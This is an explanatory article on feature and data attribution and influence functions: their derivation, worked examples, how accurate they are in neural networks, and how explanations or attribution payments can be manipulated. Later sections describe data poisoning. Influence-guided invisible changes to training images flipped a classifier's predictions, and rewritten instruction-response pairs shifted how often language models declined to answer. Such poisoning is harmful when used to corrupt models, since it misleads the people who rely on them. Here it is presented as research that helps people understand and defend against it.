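# Influence functions and the manipulation of feature and data attributions

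## Explaining a prediction by its input or by its training data

Attribution, in machine learning, means dividing responsibility for a model's output among the things that went into it. A feature attribution scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by how much it mattered to one prediction. A data attribution scores each training example by how much it mattered to the model's output. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, are a standard way to compute data attributions. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Developers use both kinds of score to find faults in models and to justify decisions, and some researchers have proposed paying data suppliers according to their scores. These uses give some people a reason to want inaccurate scores, and studies since 2017 have shown how far someone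 can change them.

Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of 10,000 past borrowers, each marked as repaid or defaulted. A new applicant fills in a form with five entries: income, existing debt, missed payments, years in the current job and age of the oldest credit account. The model predicts a 60 per cent chance of default, and the bank refuses the loan. A feature attribution for this prediction consists of five scores, one for each entry, and missed payments might have the highest. A data attribution consists of 10,000 scores, one for each past borrower, and the highest might belong to a few defaulters whose records resembled the applicant's.

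The applicant will mostly care about the five scores. The bank's analysts may learn more from the 10,000 scores, because if one of the borrowers ranked highest repaid and a clerk recorded a default, the refusal was based partly on an error. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish feature attribution, which takes the trained model as given and examines the input, from data attribution, which examines the training that produced the model.

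Scores can be positive or negative. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe data attribution as apportioning both credit and blame. A training example has positive influence on a prediction if it improves some measure of quality, such as the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and negative influence if it makes that measure worse. If the refused applicant would have defaulted, similar borrowers who defaulted had a positive influence on the prediction, and a similar borrower who repaid had a negative one.

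### Scoring the entries on the form

The simplest feature score is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each entry of the input. It measures how fast the 60 per cent would change if that entry changed slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it for image classifiers, ranked the pixels by the size of the derivative, and displayed the result as a picture they called a saliency map.

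Gradients have a known blind spot. Suppose the bank's model stops raising its estimate after the third missed payment, and the applicant has missed five. A sixth would change nothing, so the gradient for missed payments is zero, although they may be the main reason for the refusal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to deal with this. The user picks a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for images, often a black one), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

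$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the baseline applicant has a clean record and an estimated risk of 10 per cent, the five scores add up to the remaining 50 percentage points, and the score for missed payments reflects its effect on the estimate.

The explanation depends on the choice of baseline, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients split the credit equally when the baseline is (0, 0) and give all of it to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0). Neither answer is an error, because each compares the prediction with a different baseline. Whoever sets the baseline therefore has some control over the explanation.

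LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs on altered inputs, not its derivatives. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates many altered copies of the application and obtains the model's estimate for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores the entries by their Shapley values. Its widely used variant Kernel SHAP gets them from a similar regression with specially chosen weights.

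Some of the altered copies will describe people who could not exist, such as an applicant in a first job with a forty-year-old credit account. In Shapley-type methods, some of the mixed inputs may be very unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort the scores.

### Leave-one-out retraining and the Shapley value

For training data the most direct test is to take one past borrower out, train again, and see what changes. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write the resulting score as

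$$\phi_i = V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$$

where $D$ is the training set and $V$ is the performance of the model that comes out of it. To explain a single refusal, one can put the applicant's estimated risk in place of $V$. This is leave-one-out retraining, and for the bank it means 10,000 further training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives that cost as the motive for influence functions, which estimate the effect from derivatives, without retraining.

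Scoring training examples by removing them one at a time can also understate the influence of similar examples. If two past borrowers have almost identical records and both defaulted, removing either one leaves nearly the same information in the other's record. Each therefore scores close to zero, even if removing both would sharply lower the applicant's estimated risk. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that removing an example removes only the information unique to it, while the information it shares with similar examples stays in the training set.

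The Shapley value handles this case better. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Let the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and give each player the average of what they added on joining:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(\mathrm{Pre}^{\pi}_i \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(\mathrm{Pre}^{\pi}_i\big)\Big]$$

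Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, $\mathrm{Pre}^{\pi}_i$ is the set of players who joined before $i$, and $v$ is the payoff of a group.

SHAP applies the Shapley value to features by treating the entries on the form as the players and the estimated risk as the payoff. It fills in an absent entry with values from reference data and averages the resulting estimates. Suppose that, with three other entries held fixed, the estimate is 10 per cent with income and missed payments both absent, 20 per cent with income only, 30 per cent with missed payments only, and 60 per cent with both. If income is added first, it raises the estimate by 10 points, and missed payments then raises it by 40. In the other order, missed payments adds 20 points and income adds 30. The averages are 20 points for income and 30 for missed payments, which add up to the full rise of 50.

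In data attribution, the players are training examples. Suppose the bank's estimate for the applicant is 40 per cent when it trains without either of the twin defaulters, and 60 per cent when it trains with one or both. Whichever twin is added first raises the estimate by 20 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 10 points, whereas leave-one-out retraining gave each zero.

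Ghorbani and Zou called their version, with the model's performance as the payoff, Data Shapley. They showed that, up to a constant factor, it is the only valuation that meets three conditions: an example that never changes performance gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get the same score, and scores for separate test cases add up. They wanted a way to decide how much to pay people for their data, such as 1,000 patients whose medical histories are used to train a predictor of heart disease. This use of the scores is usually called data valuation. They also used the scores to look for wrong labels in three data sets, inspecting examples from the lowest score upwards. Shapley scores found the wrong labels soonest, while leave-one-out scores did about as well as random inspection on two of the three models.

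Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation in both settings, since $n$ players form $2^n$ groups. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for features at about 20. For data, each group requires a training run, so practitioners sample random orders instead. The two settings have similar methods beyond the Shapley value too. Zhang and colleagues pair LIME with datamodels, which fit a linear model to predict an output from the list of training examples used. Because the techniques are so similar, a weakness in one family probably has a counterpart in the other.

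### Measuring how far an explanation has moved

Most attack studies need to measure how much two explanations differ. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used two measures that compare rankings, so both work for features and for training examples.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings in full. It is 1 when they agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the number of places an item has moved and $n$ is the number of items. Top-k overlap counts how many of the $k$ highest-scoring items are still in the top $k$ after the ranking changes. The example below shows the five entries on the loan form ranked by importance, with two changes to that ranking.

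| Entry | Original rank | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Existing debt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Income | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Rank correlation with original** | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Top-2 overlap with original** | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

In each case two items move by two places, so the sum of squares is 8 and the correlation is 0.6. But an applicant who is given only the two main reasons would see no difference after change A, and after change B would be told that the main problem was income rather than missed payments. With 10,000 training examples the measures can differ far more, because thousands of borrowers with scores near zero can swap ranks without affecting anyone. Top-k overlap is the measure to use when a bank shows or pays only the top few.

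Explanations of the same prediction can have a low correlation even when no one has manipulated them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six feature attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 without any attack.

### Fragility, manipulation and poisoning

Ghorbani and colleagues call an interpretation fragile if an image can be changed so that it looks the same to a person and gets the same label, but has a substantially different interpretation. The change need not be deliberate, and they name measurement bias as well as adversaries as a possible source. If a clerk rounds the income figure on the loan form and the application is still refused, but the top reason switches from missed payments to income, the explanation is fragile. LIME can be unreliable even when the form is unchanged, because it works from a sample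 of altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME's explanations introduces uncertainty of its own.

Manipulation means deliberately choosing a change for the explanation it will produce, while keeping the predictions nearly the same. Fragility makes this easier. A study of fragility has to show that small changes alter the explanation, but a study of manipulation must also show that a particular person could find the right change and would gain by it.

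Data poisoning targets a model's predictions rather than attributions. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe it as inserting malicious examples into the training data to manipulate specific predictions, and Ghorbani and Zou mention wrong labels as a simple form of it. A fraudster who adds invented records to the bank's files so that his own application succeeds has poisoned the model. If the same records left every decision unchanged and only moved his name up a list of valued contributors, he would have manipulated a data attribution. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that the literature rarely considers participants who change their scores while the model stays useful.

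Manipulating an explanation may be harder to notice than poisoning a model, because a poisoned model makes at least some wrong decisions, whereas after a successful manipulation of the explanation the same people get loans as before. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call for explanations that stay stable under a small change that doesn't affect the decision, but change markedly when an attack on the input overturns it.

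### Where a manipulator can act

An attacker can target the input, the trained model or the training data. The applicant, or a broker, controls the input. Ghorbani and colleagues altered only the input image and kept the network's weights fixed.

The bank controls the trained model, and it might want a regulator to see missed payments at the top of the list when the decisive entry was one it may not lawfully use. Rewriting the same function in a different form would not fool gradient methods because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, any two networks that compute the same function have identical gradients. The bank would have to change the function while keeping its decisions on real applicants the same. It could do this because a gradient depends on the model's estimates for applications slightly different from the real one, and LIME and SHAP depend on its estimates for applications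 that nobody made.

Suppliers control the training data they provide. If the bank buys records from several credit agencies and pays each one according to the attribution scores of its records, each agency gains from raising its own scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that inflate such payments.

These people also differ in what they can see. The bank has the model, the data and the explanation method. An agency has its own records and perhaps a rough idea of everyone else's, and an applicant may have only a refusal letter. In security research, a threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. An attack that is easy under one threat model can be infeasible under another.

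## How influence functions score training examples and their features

Statisticians developed influence functions decades before they were applied to neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator, such as a mean, as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied its first derivative. The derivative describes how far the estimate moves when a tiny share of the data shifts to some value $y$. For the mean, it equals $y$ minus the mean, which has no limit, so one extreme observation can move the mean by any amount. Hampel used this derivative to compare estimators that resist such observations, including trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values.

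Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure for finding which observations determined a fitted line. It combines how badly the line misses an observation with the variances of the residuals and the predicted values, which depend on how unusual the observation's inputs are. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a few cases can strongly influence a least-squares fit, so the fitted model may reflect the oddities of those cases more than the overall relationship. Their data sets were small by present standards, and one example had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

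Hampel's derivative relies on the true distribution behind the data, and Cook (1986) thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" to someone changing the weights of individual cases. The derivation now common in machine learning avoids this difficulty by starting from a finite training set rather than the true distribution. It comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which applied the technique to modern image classifiers. Koh and Liang wrote that machine learning had made little use of influence functions because the second derivatives take a lot of computation and the theory assumes smooth, convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

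### Deriving the score

Let the training examples be $z_1, \dots, z_n$, let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$. Training chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift to a new value $\theta_\epsilon$, which minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

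$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, and one can therefore differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$:

$$\big[\nabla^2 R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \theta_\epsilon)\big]\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero removes the second term in the brackets. What remains there is the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and solving for the derivative gives

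$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

That is the influence of the example on the parameters. To get its influence on the loss at a test example, multiply by the gradient of the test loss, as the chain rule requires:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Every quantity on the right is computed with the already trained model. Each training example starts with weight $1/n$, so removing it means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

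The derivation requires that the loss has second derivatives, that the model sits at the minimum of the training loss (otherwise the gradient of $R$ is not zero at the start), and that the Hessian has an inverse. Koh and Liang ensure the inverse exists by assuming that the training loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that its Hessian is positive definite at the minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meets all these conditions once training has converged. A deep network usually does not, so its scores can be badly wrong.

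### What each factor does

The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ measures how much, and in which direction, the loss on the training example $z$ changes when each parameter increases slightly. It is close to zero for an example that the model fits well. A borrower with a spotless record who defaulted has a large gradient, because the model gave default a low probability.

How far the parameters move in response to the pull depends on the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would sharply raise the loss on many other borrowers, the Hessian is large in that direction and its inverse shrinks the score. An unusual example often pulls in a direction in which the rest of the data hardly vary, so it meets little resistance and gets a high score.

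The gradient of the test loss then isolates the part of the movement that affects one prediction. A past borrower may substantially change how the model treats old credit accounts but have no influence on the decision about an applicant with only new accounts.

Logistic regression shows the factors plainly. Let the labels $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example, and let $q_{\text{test}}$ be the same probability for the test example. The formula becomes

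$$\mathcal{I} = -(q_{\text{test}}\,y_{\text{test}})\,(q\,y)\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x.$$

Koh and Liang tested how much $q$ and the Hessian matter, using a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out $q$, many images with almost no influence received high scores. When they left out the Hessian, every training 7 was scored as helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were 7s themselves. The model treated them as very different from the test image, and training on them made it less confident that the test image was a 7. Explaining a prediction by showing the most similar training images would miss these cases.

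### A worked example with three numbers

The simplest model estimates a mean. Suppose the training values are 1, 2 and 6, the test value is 4, and the loss is $\tfrac12(y - \theta)^2$. The minimum is at $\theta = 3$, and the second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta - y$. For the training value 6 it equals $-3$ and for the test value it equals $-1$, which gives

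$$\mathcal{I}(6, 4) = -(-1)\cdot 1 \cdot (-3) = -3.$$

Removing 6 takes away a weight of one third. The influence of 6 on the parameter is $+3$, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will move by $-1$, from 3 to 2, and that the test loss will rise by 1. Retraining on 1 and 2 alone moves $\theta$ by $-1.5$, to 1.5, and the test loss rises by 2.625, from 0.5 to 3.125. The same calculation for all three values gives this table.

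| Value removed | Influence score | Predicted change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.667 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.333 | −0.375 |
| 6 | −3 | +1 | +2.625 |

The predictions are in the right order but have the wrong sizes. Part of the error comes from estimating the change in the parameter. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the value 6, the exact minimum is at $(3 + 6\epsilon)/(1 + \epsilon)$, which is a curve, but the formula follows its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$. The formula therefore divides by the original Hessian, which is 1, although the two remaining values supply only two thirds of that curvature. Dividing by two thirds changes the predicted move from $-1$ to the true value of $-1.5$.

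The rest of the error arises because the test loss is also curved. Its slope at $\theta = 3$ is $-1$, so along the tangent a move of $-1.5$ would raise the loss by 1.5. But the slope steepens as $\theta$ moves away from 4, which adds another 1.125. The two errors can also have opposite signs. When the value 1 is removed, the estimate moves further than predicted, but it moves towards the test value, where the loss flattens out, so the formula overstates the benefit overall.

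With 10,000 values instead of three, the error in the predicted move of the mean would be about one part in 10,000. Large data sets do not always help so much. In ordinary least-squares regression, removing an example moves the coefficients by the predicted amount divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its inputs are. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. A regression with 1,000 coefficients and 2,000 examples therefore has an average leverage of one half, and removing an example with that leverage moves the coefficients twice as far as the influence function predicts. (In the example above, $h$ is one third for each value.)

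In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) still describe influence functions as the basis of the leading practical approaches to data attribution. But they find that for models with about as many parameters as training examples, or more, influence functions are often imprecise and tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples, as the leverage correction would suggest.

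### Which sign means helpful

The value 6 scores $-3$ and is the only one of the three whose removal makes the prediction for 4 worse. A helpful example scores below zero in this formula because the score is the rate at which the test loss rises as the example gains weight, and a helpful example makes the loss fall. Hammoudeh and Lowd reverse the sign, so that positive influence improves the prediction. Koh and Liang give the formula as above, but they plot $-\mathcal{I}$ when showing which images helped a prediction, so that the most helpful images have the highest values.

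Several later papers print the formula with its minus sign but treat the highest score as the most valuable. Taken literally, this would be a serious mistake, because a buyer of data who ranked the three numbers by $\mathcal{I}$ would pay for the 1 first and the 6 last. Wang and colleagues, who studied suppliers trying to inflate their payments, print the minus sign and pay for the examples with the highest scores, but other parts of their paper indicate that they mean the reversed sign. They expect a mislabelled example to have negative influence, and one of their attacks maximises a simplified score that is the plain product of two gradients, with no minus sign. They took the attribution methods for their experiments from a software library called dattri, so their reported payments use whichever sign that library returns.

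Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) are less consistent about the sign in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. (The 2026 conference version is titled *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*.) Their attacker trains a model so that chosen examples rise in the influence ranking. The 2024 paper defines influence with a minus sign and ranks examples from highest score to lowest, treating the highest as the most valuable. In its appendix, the procedure for computing scores omits the minus sign, while the procedure for building the attacker's objective keeps it. If their software had mixed the signs this way, the attack would have pushed its targets down the ranking. The attack's high success rate suggests that the software used one sign throughout.

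The choice of sign also affects how to read a theorem in the same paper. Yadav and colleagues construct a training example that no logistic regression model can place at the top of the ranking. Under the printed formula, this example is an exact copy of the test example. It scores below zero under every model, although hardly any example could be more useful for predicting the test example. With the sign reversed, the theorem still holds, but the copy always scores above zero. The example that no model can place at the top is then one with the same label as the test example and the opposite features.

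The influence formula can also keep its minus sign and still rank helpful examples at the top. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a positive score means that extra weight on the example raises the measured quantity. That quantity is the log-likelihood of a behaviour they want from a language model, which should be high, unlike a loss, so helpful examples get the highest scores.

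| Work | What the printed formula measures | Highest score under that formula | How the work treats high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Test loss | Most harmful | Plots the negative, so that helpful is high |
| Yadav and colleagues (2024) | Test loss | Most harmful | Ranks the highest as most valuable |
| Wang and colleagues | Test loss | Most harmful | Pays the highest |
| Luo and colleagues | Likelihood of a wanted behaviour | Most helpful | Labels the highest helpful |

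### Computing the scores for a large model

The formula looks cheap next to retraining, but the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a million million entries. With $p$ parameters, forming it takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting it another $p^3$. Koh and Liang avoided doing either. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without ever writing the matrix down, at roughly the cost of computing a gradient, and such products are enough to find the vector

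$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

This vector depends only on the test example. Given this vector, the score of each training example is a single product, $-s_{\text{test}}^\top \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. The bank would compute $s_{\text{test}}$ once for the refused applicant, then compute one gradient for each of its 10,000 borrowers.

They found $s_{\text{test}}$ in two ways. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving large linear systems, gives an accurate answer but goes through the whole training set at every step. The faster way builds on the series

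$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots,$$

which converges if one first scales the loss so that the Hessian is not too large. At each step the method replaces the full Hessian with that of one randomly chosen training example. The result is noisy, and Koh and Liang averaged ten repeats of 5,000 steps each. On a training set of 55,000 images this gave accurate scores in fewer steps than there were images. Even a single repeat picked out the most influential ones.

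### Agreement with retraining

To check whether the scores predict the effects of retraining, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits and chose a test image it misclassified. They removed the 500 training images with the largest scores one at a time, retraining each time. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely, as they should for a model that satisfies the assumptions.

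They then tried a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, which did not meet the assumptions. It had only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of the digits so that they could retrain it repeatedly. After 500,000 steps it had still not reached a minimum, and its Hessian was not positive definite. They added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a correction called damping, so that they could invert it. Over the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

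Losses with a kink need a different fix. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line and then stays at zero. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink. Influence scores computed from this loss greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. Koh and Liang kept the trained model but computed the scores from a smooth curve that closely follows the hinge, and the correlation with retraining results rose to 0.95. With a much smoother curve, it was still 0.91.

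These checks covered only the images that the formula had ranked as most influential. In them, high scores usually corresponded to real effects, but the checks could not have revealed an influential image that the formula had scored near zero. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. In the three-number example, the predicted and actual changes have a correlation above 0.95, even though the largest prediction is less than half the true value.

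Influence scores also revealed a difference between two models that could not be seen from their accuracy. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine and the top layer of Inception v3, a large image network, to tell dogs from fish, then chose a picture of a fish that both classified correctly. For the support vector machine, the influential training images were similar to the test picture in their pixels. Of these, the fish were mostly helpful and the dogs mostly harmful. For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel similarity. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive markings of clownfish, and some of the other most helpful images were of dogs.

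### Finding mislabelled examples

Without a trustworthy test set, one can still measure how much each training example influences its own loss. When the assumptions hold, the score $\mathcal{I}(z, z)$ is never positive, because giving an example more weight cannot worsen the model's fit to it. The size of the score estimates how much worse the model would predict the example if it had not trained on it. In the three-number example, the scores are $-4$, $-1$ and $-9$, and the outlier, 6, has the score furthest from zero. Wrongly labelled examples also tend to have scores far from zero, because little else in the data supports their labels.

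Koh and Liang tried this on spam detection with 4,147 training emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of them and simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects the wrong labels. Checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much sooner than checking at random. The result held over 40 repeats with different flipped labels.

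Ghorbani and Zou found that leave-one-out scores, which influence functions approximate, were often no better than random inspection at finding wrong labels, but they scored something different from Koh and Liang. They measured how removing an example changed the model's performance on other data, and that change is usually tiny when thousands of examples remain. Koh and Liang measured the effect on the example itself, where a wrong label matters most.

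### Scoring the features of a training example

The derivation so far changes how much an example counts and leaves its content alone. One can equally keep the weight and change the content. Let $z = (x, y)$ be a training example with features $x$, and let $z_\delta = (x + \delta, y)$ be a copy with slightly different features. Moving a weight $\epsilon$ from the original to the copy changes the parameters at the rate

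$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta, \hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\big),$$

and at $\epsilon = 1/n$ the copy has replaced the original completely. When $\delta$ is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\,\delta$, where $\nabla_x$ differentiates with respect to the features. Multiplying by the test gradient as before gives Koh and Liang's perturbation formula:

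$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert}}(z, z_{\text{test}})^\top = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The result has one number for each feature. For a training image, these numbers form a map of its pixels. If pixel $j$ changes by a small amount $\delta_j$ and the model is retrained on the changed image, the test loss changes by about $\delta_j/n$ times the $j$-th number. This differs from a saliency map, which shows how a fixed model responds to the pixels of the test image.

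Weight scores and feature scores can disagree. In the three-number example, each training value can be treated as a single feature. The mixed derivative is $-1$, and all three values get a feature score of $-1$, although their weight scores are 2, 1 and $-3$. The feature scores are equal because raising any one of the values by 1 moves the mean by a third. The formula predicts that this change will lower the test loss by 0.333, and it actually lowers it by 0.278.

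Words do not change by small amounts, so text requires the first equation, which does not need a small $\delta$. It scores a word swap by the difference in influence between the original sentence and the same sentence with that word swapped. Koh and Liang recommended this method for text and other discrete data.

Koh and Liang used both kinds of score together in a study of hospital readmissions. They trained a logistic regression on some 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 readmissions among 4 children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores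 for one misclassified child showed that the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The one who had not been readmitted was strongly helpful, and the other three were strongly harmful. Feature scores for these four patients showed that the marker for being a child accounted for a large part of their influence. With only the data attribution, an analyst would know which patients to examine but would have to guess which of their features mattered.

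Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2022) also combined feature attribution with training-example attribution. The perturbation formula gives both from one derivation, but it makes the same assumptions as the weight score and requires inverting the same Hessian.

*How Biased Are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2023) computes fairness influence functions, which differ from ordinary influence functions despite the similar name. They divide a classifier's bias among its input features using global sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the variation in an output comes from the variation in each input. If the bank approved 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, the analysis would show how much of the gap came from income and how much from missed payments. It examines a finished classifier without reweighting training examples or using a Hessian, so it is closer to feature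 attribution, applied to a whole population instead of one prediction. Yadav and colleagues nonetheless cite the paper in a list of works that apply influence functions to fairness, alongside methods that do reweight training data.

### Changing a prediction through a training image

The perturbation formula also identifies the change to a training image that would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. Koh and Liang used this to attack the Inception classifier of dogs and fish, which had 1,800 training images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They tried to flip each of these 591 correct predictions by making an invisible change to one training image and retraining the model, and succeeded for 335 (57 per cent). Altering two training images per test image flipped 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one. In another trial they targeted 30 photographs of one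 dog at once, and one altered training image flipped 16 of them.

This is data poisoning, because it aims to cause a wrong prediction. It exploits a model's heavy reliance on a few training examples. The most effective images to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled, so they already had a high loss and therefore a large influence. The image that, once altered, flipped the predictions for the 16 photographs contained both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image.

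The attacker in these trials had more power than most real attackers would. Koh and Liang knew the model and all of its training data, and they could retrain at will. They also kept each alteration so small that rounding to the usual 256 levels of brightness would erase it, so a supplier could not deliver it in an ordinary picture file. The changes were much easier to detect inside the network than in the pixels. An altered image had moved by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the whole of that distance when measured in the network's last layer of features. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as training sets grow.

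Later work on language models partly supports them. *Infusion*, a 2026 study by Rosser and colleagues, also used influence functions to choose and alter training examples. According to Luo and colleagues, the attack reliably changed behaviour only in vision models, and its effects in language models faded with longer training.

Luo and colleagues made much larger changes to the content of examples and did not try to hide them. They trained four open language models, of between one and seven billion parameters, on pairs of instructions and responses, and tried to change how often the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence scores to select 2.5 per cent of the pairs. Deleting these pairs or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, even though the scores are supposed to predict the effect of exactly this kind of change. Rewriting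 the responses while keeping the instructions made the models decline more often or less often, as intended, and the shift was larger than when the researchers rewrote randomly chosen pairs. Luo and colleagues do not count this as a confirmation of the formula, because a rewritten response has a different gradient from the one the formula used.

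## How accurate influence functions are in neural networks

Like Luo and colleagues, other researchers have found that their influence scores failed to predict the effects of deletion. In deep networks, reported correlations between the scores and the results of leave-one-out retraining range from below zero to above 0.9. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether the low correlations are due to a flaw in the method or in the test.

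### Why the assumptions fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point. A deep network often has more parameters than training examples, so many settings of those parameters fit the data equally well. The loss is flat along a line of these settings, which means its curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. The loss may even curve downwards in other directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the formula as undefined under these conditions.

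Developers tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to invert directly.

Most practical methods begin with two repairs. One is the damping that Koh and Liang used, with a constant $\lambda$. The other drops part of the Hessian. For a network with outputs $y$, the exact matrix is

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial y_{ik}}\,\nabla^2_\theta\, y_{ik},$$

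where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $A_i$ the second derivatives of that example's loss $\ell_i$ with respect to the outputs. The first sum alone is the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$. It never curves downwards if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Researchers therefore often invert $G + \lambda I$, and lose the second sum, which describes how the network's outputs bend as its parameters change.

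### Making the calculation feasible

Koh and Liang avoided inverting the Hessian by using a random series called LiSSA. It drops the later terms of the series, which matter most in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the largest curvature is 1, the inverse Hessian multiplies a direction with curvature $h$ by $1/h$, but $J$ terms of the series multiply it by $(1-(1-h)^J)/h$. For $h = 0.01$, 5,000 terms give the right answer of 100. For $h = 0.0001$, they give about 3,900 instead of 10,000. Cutting the series short therefore acts like extra damping, as Bae, Ng and colleagues point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022).

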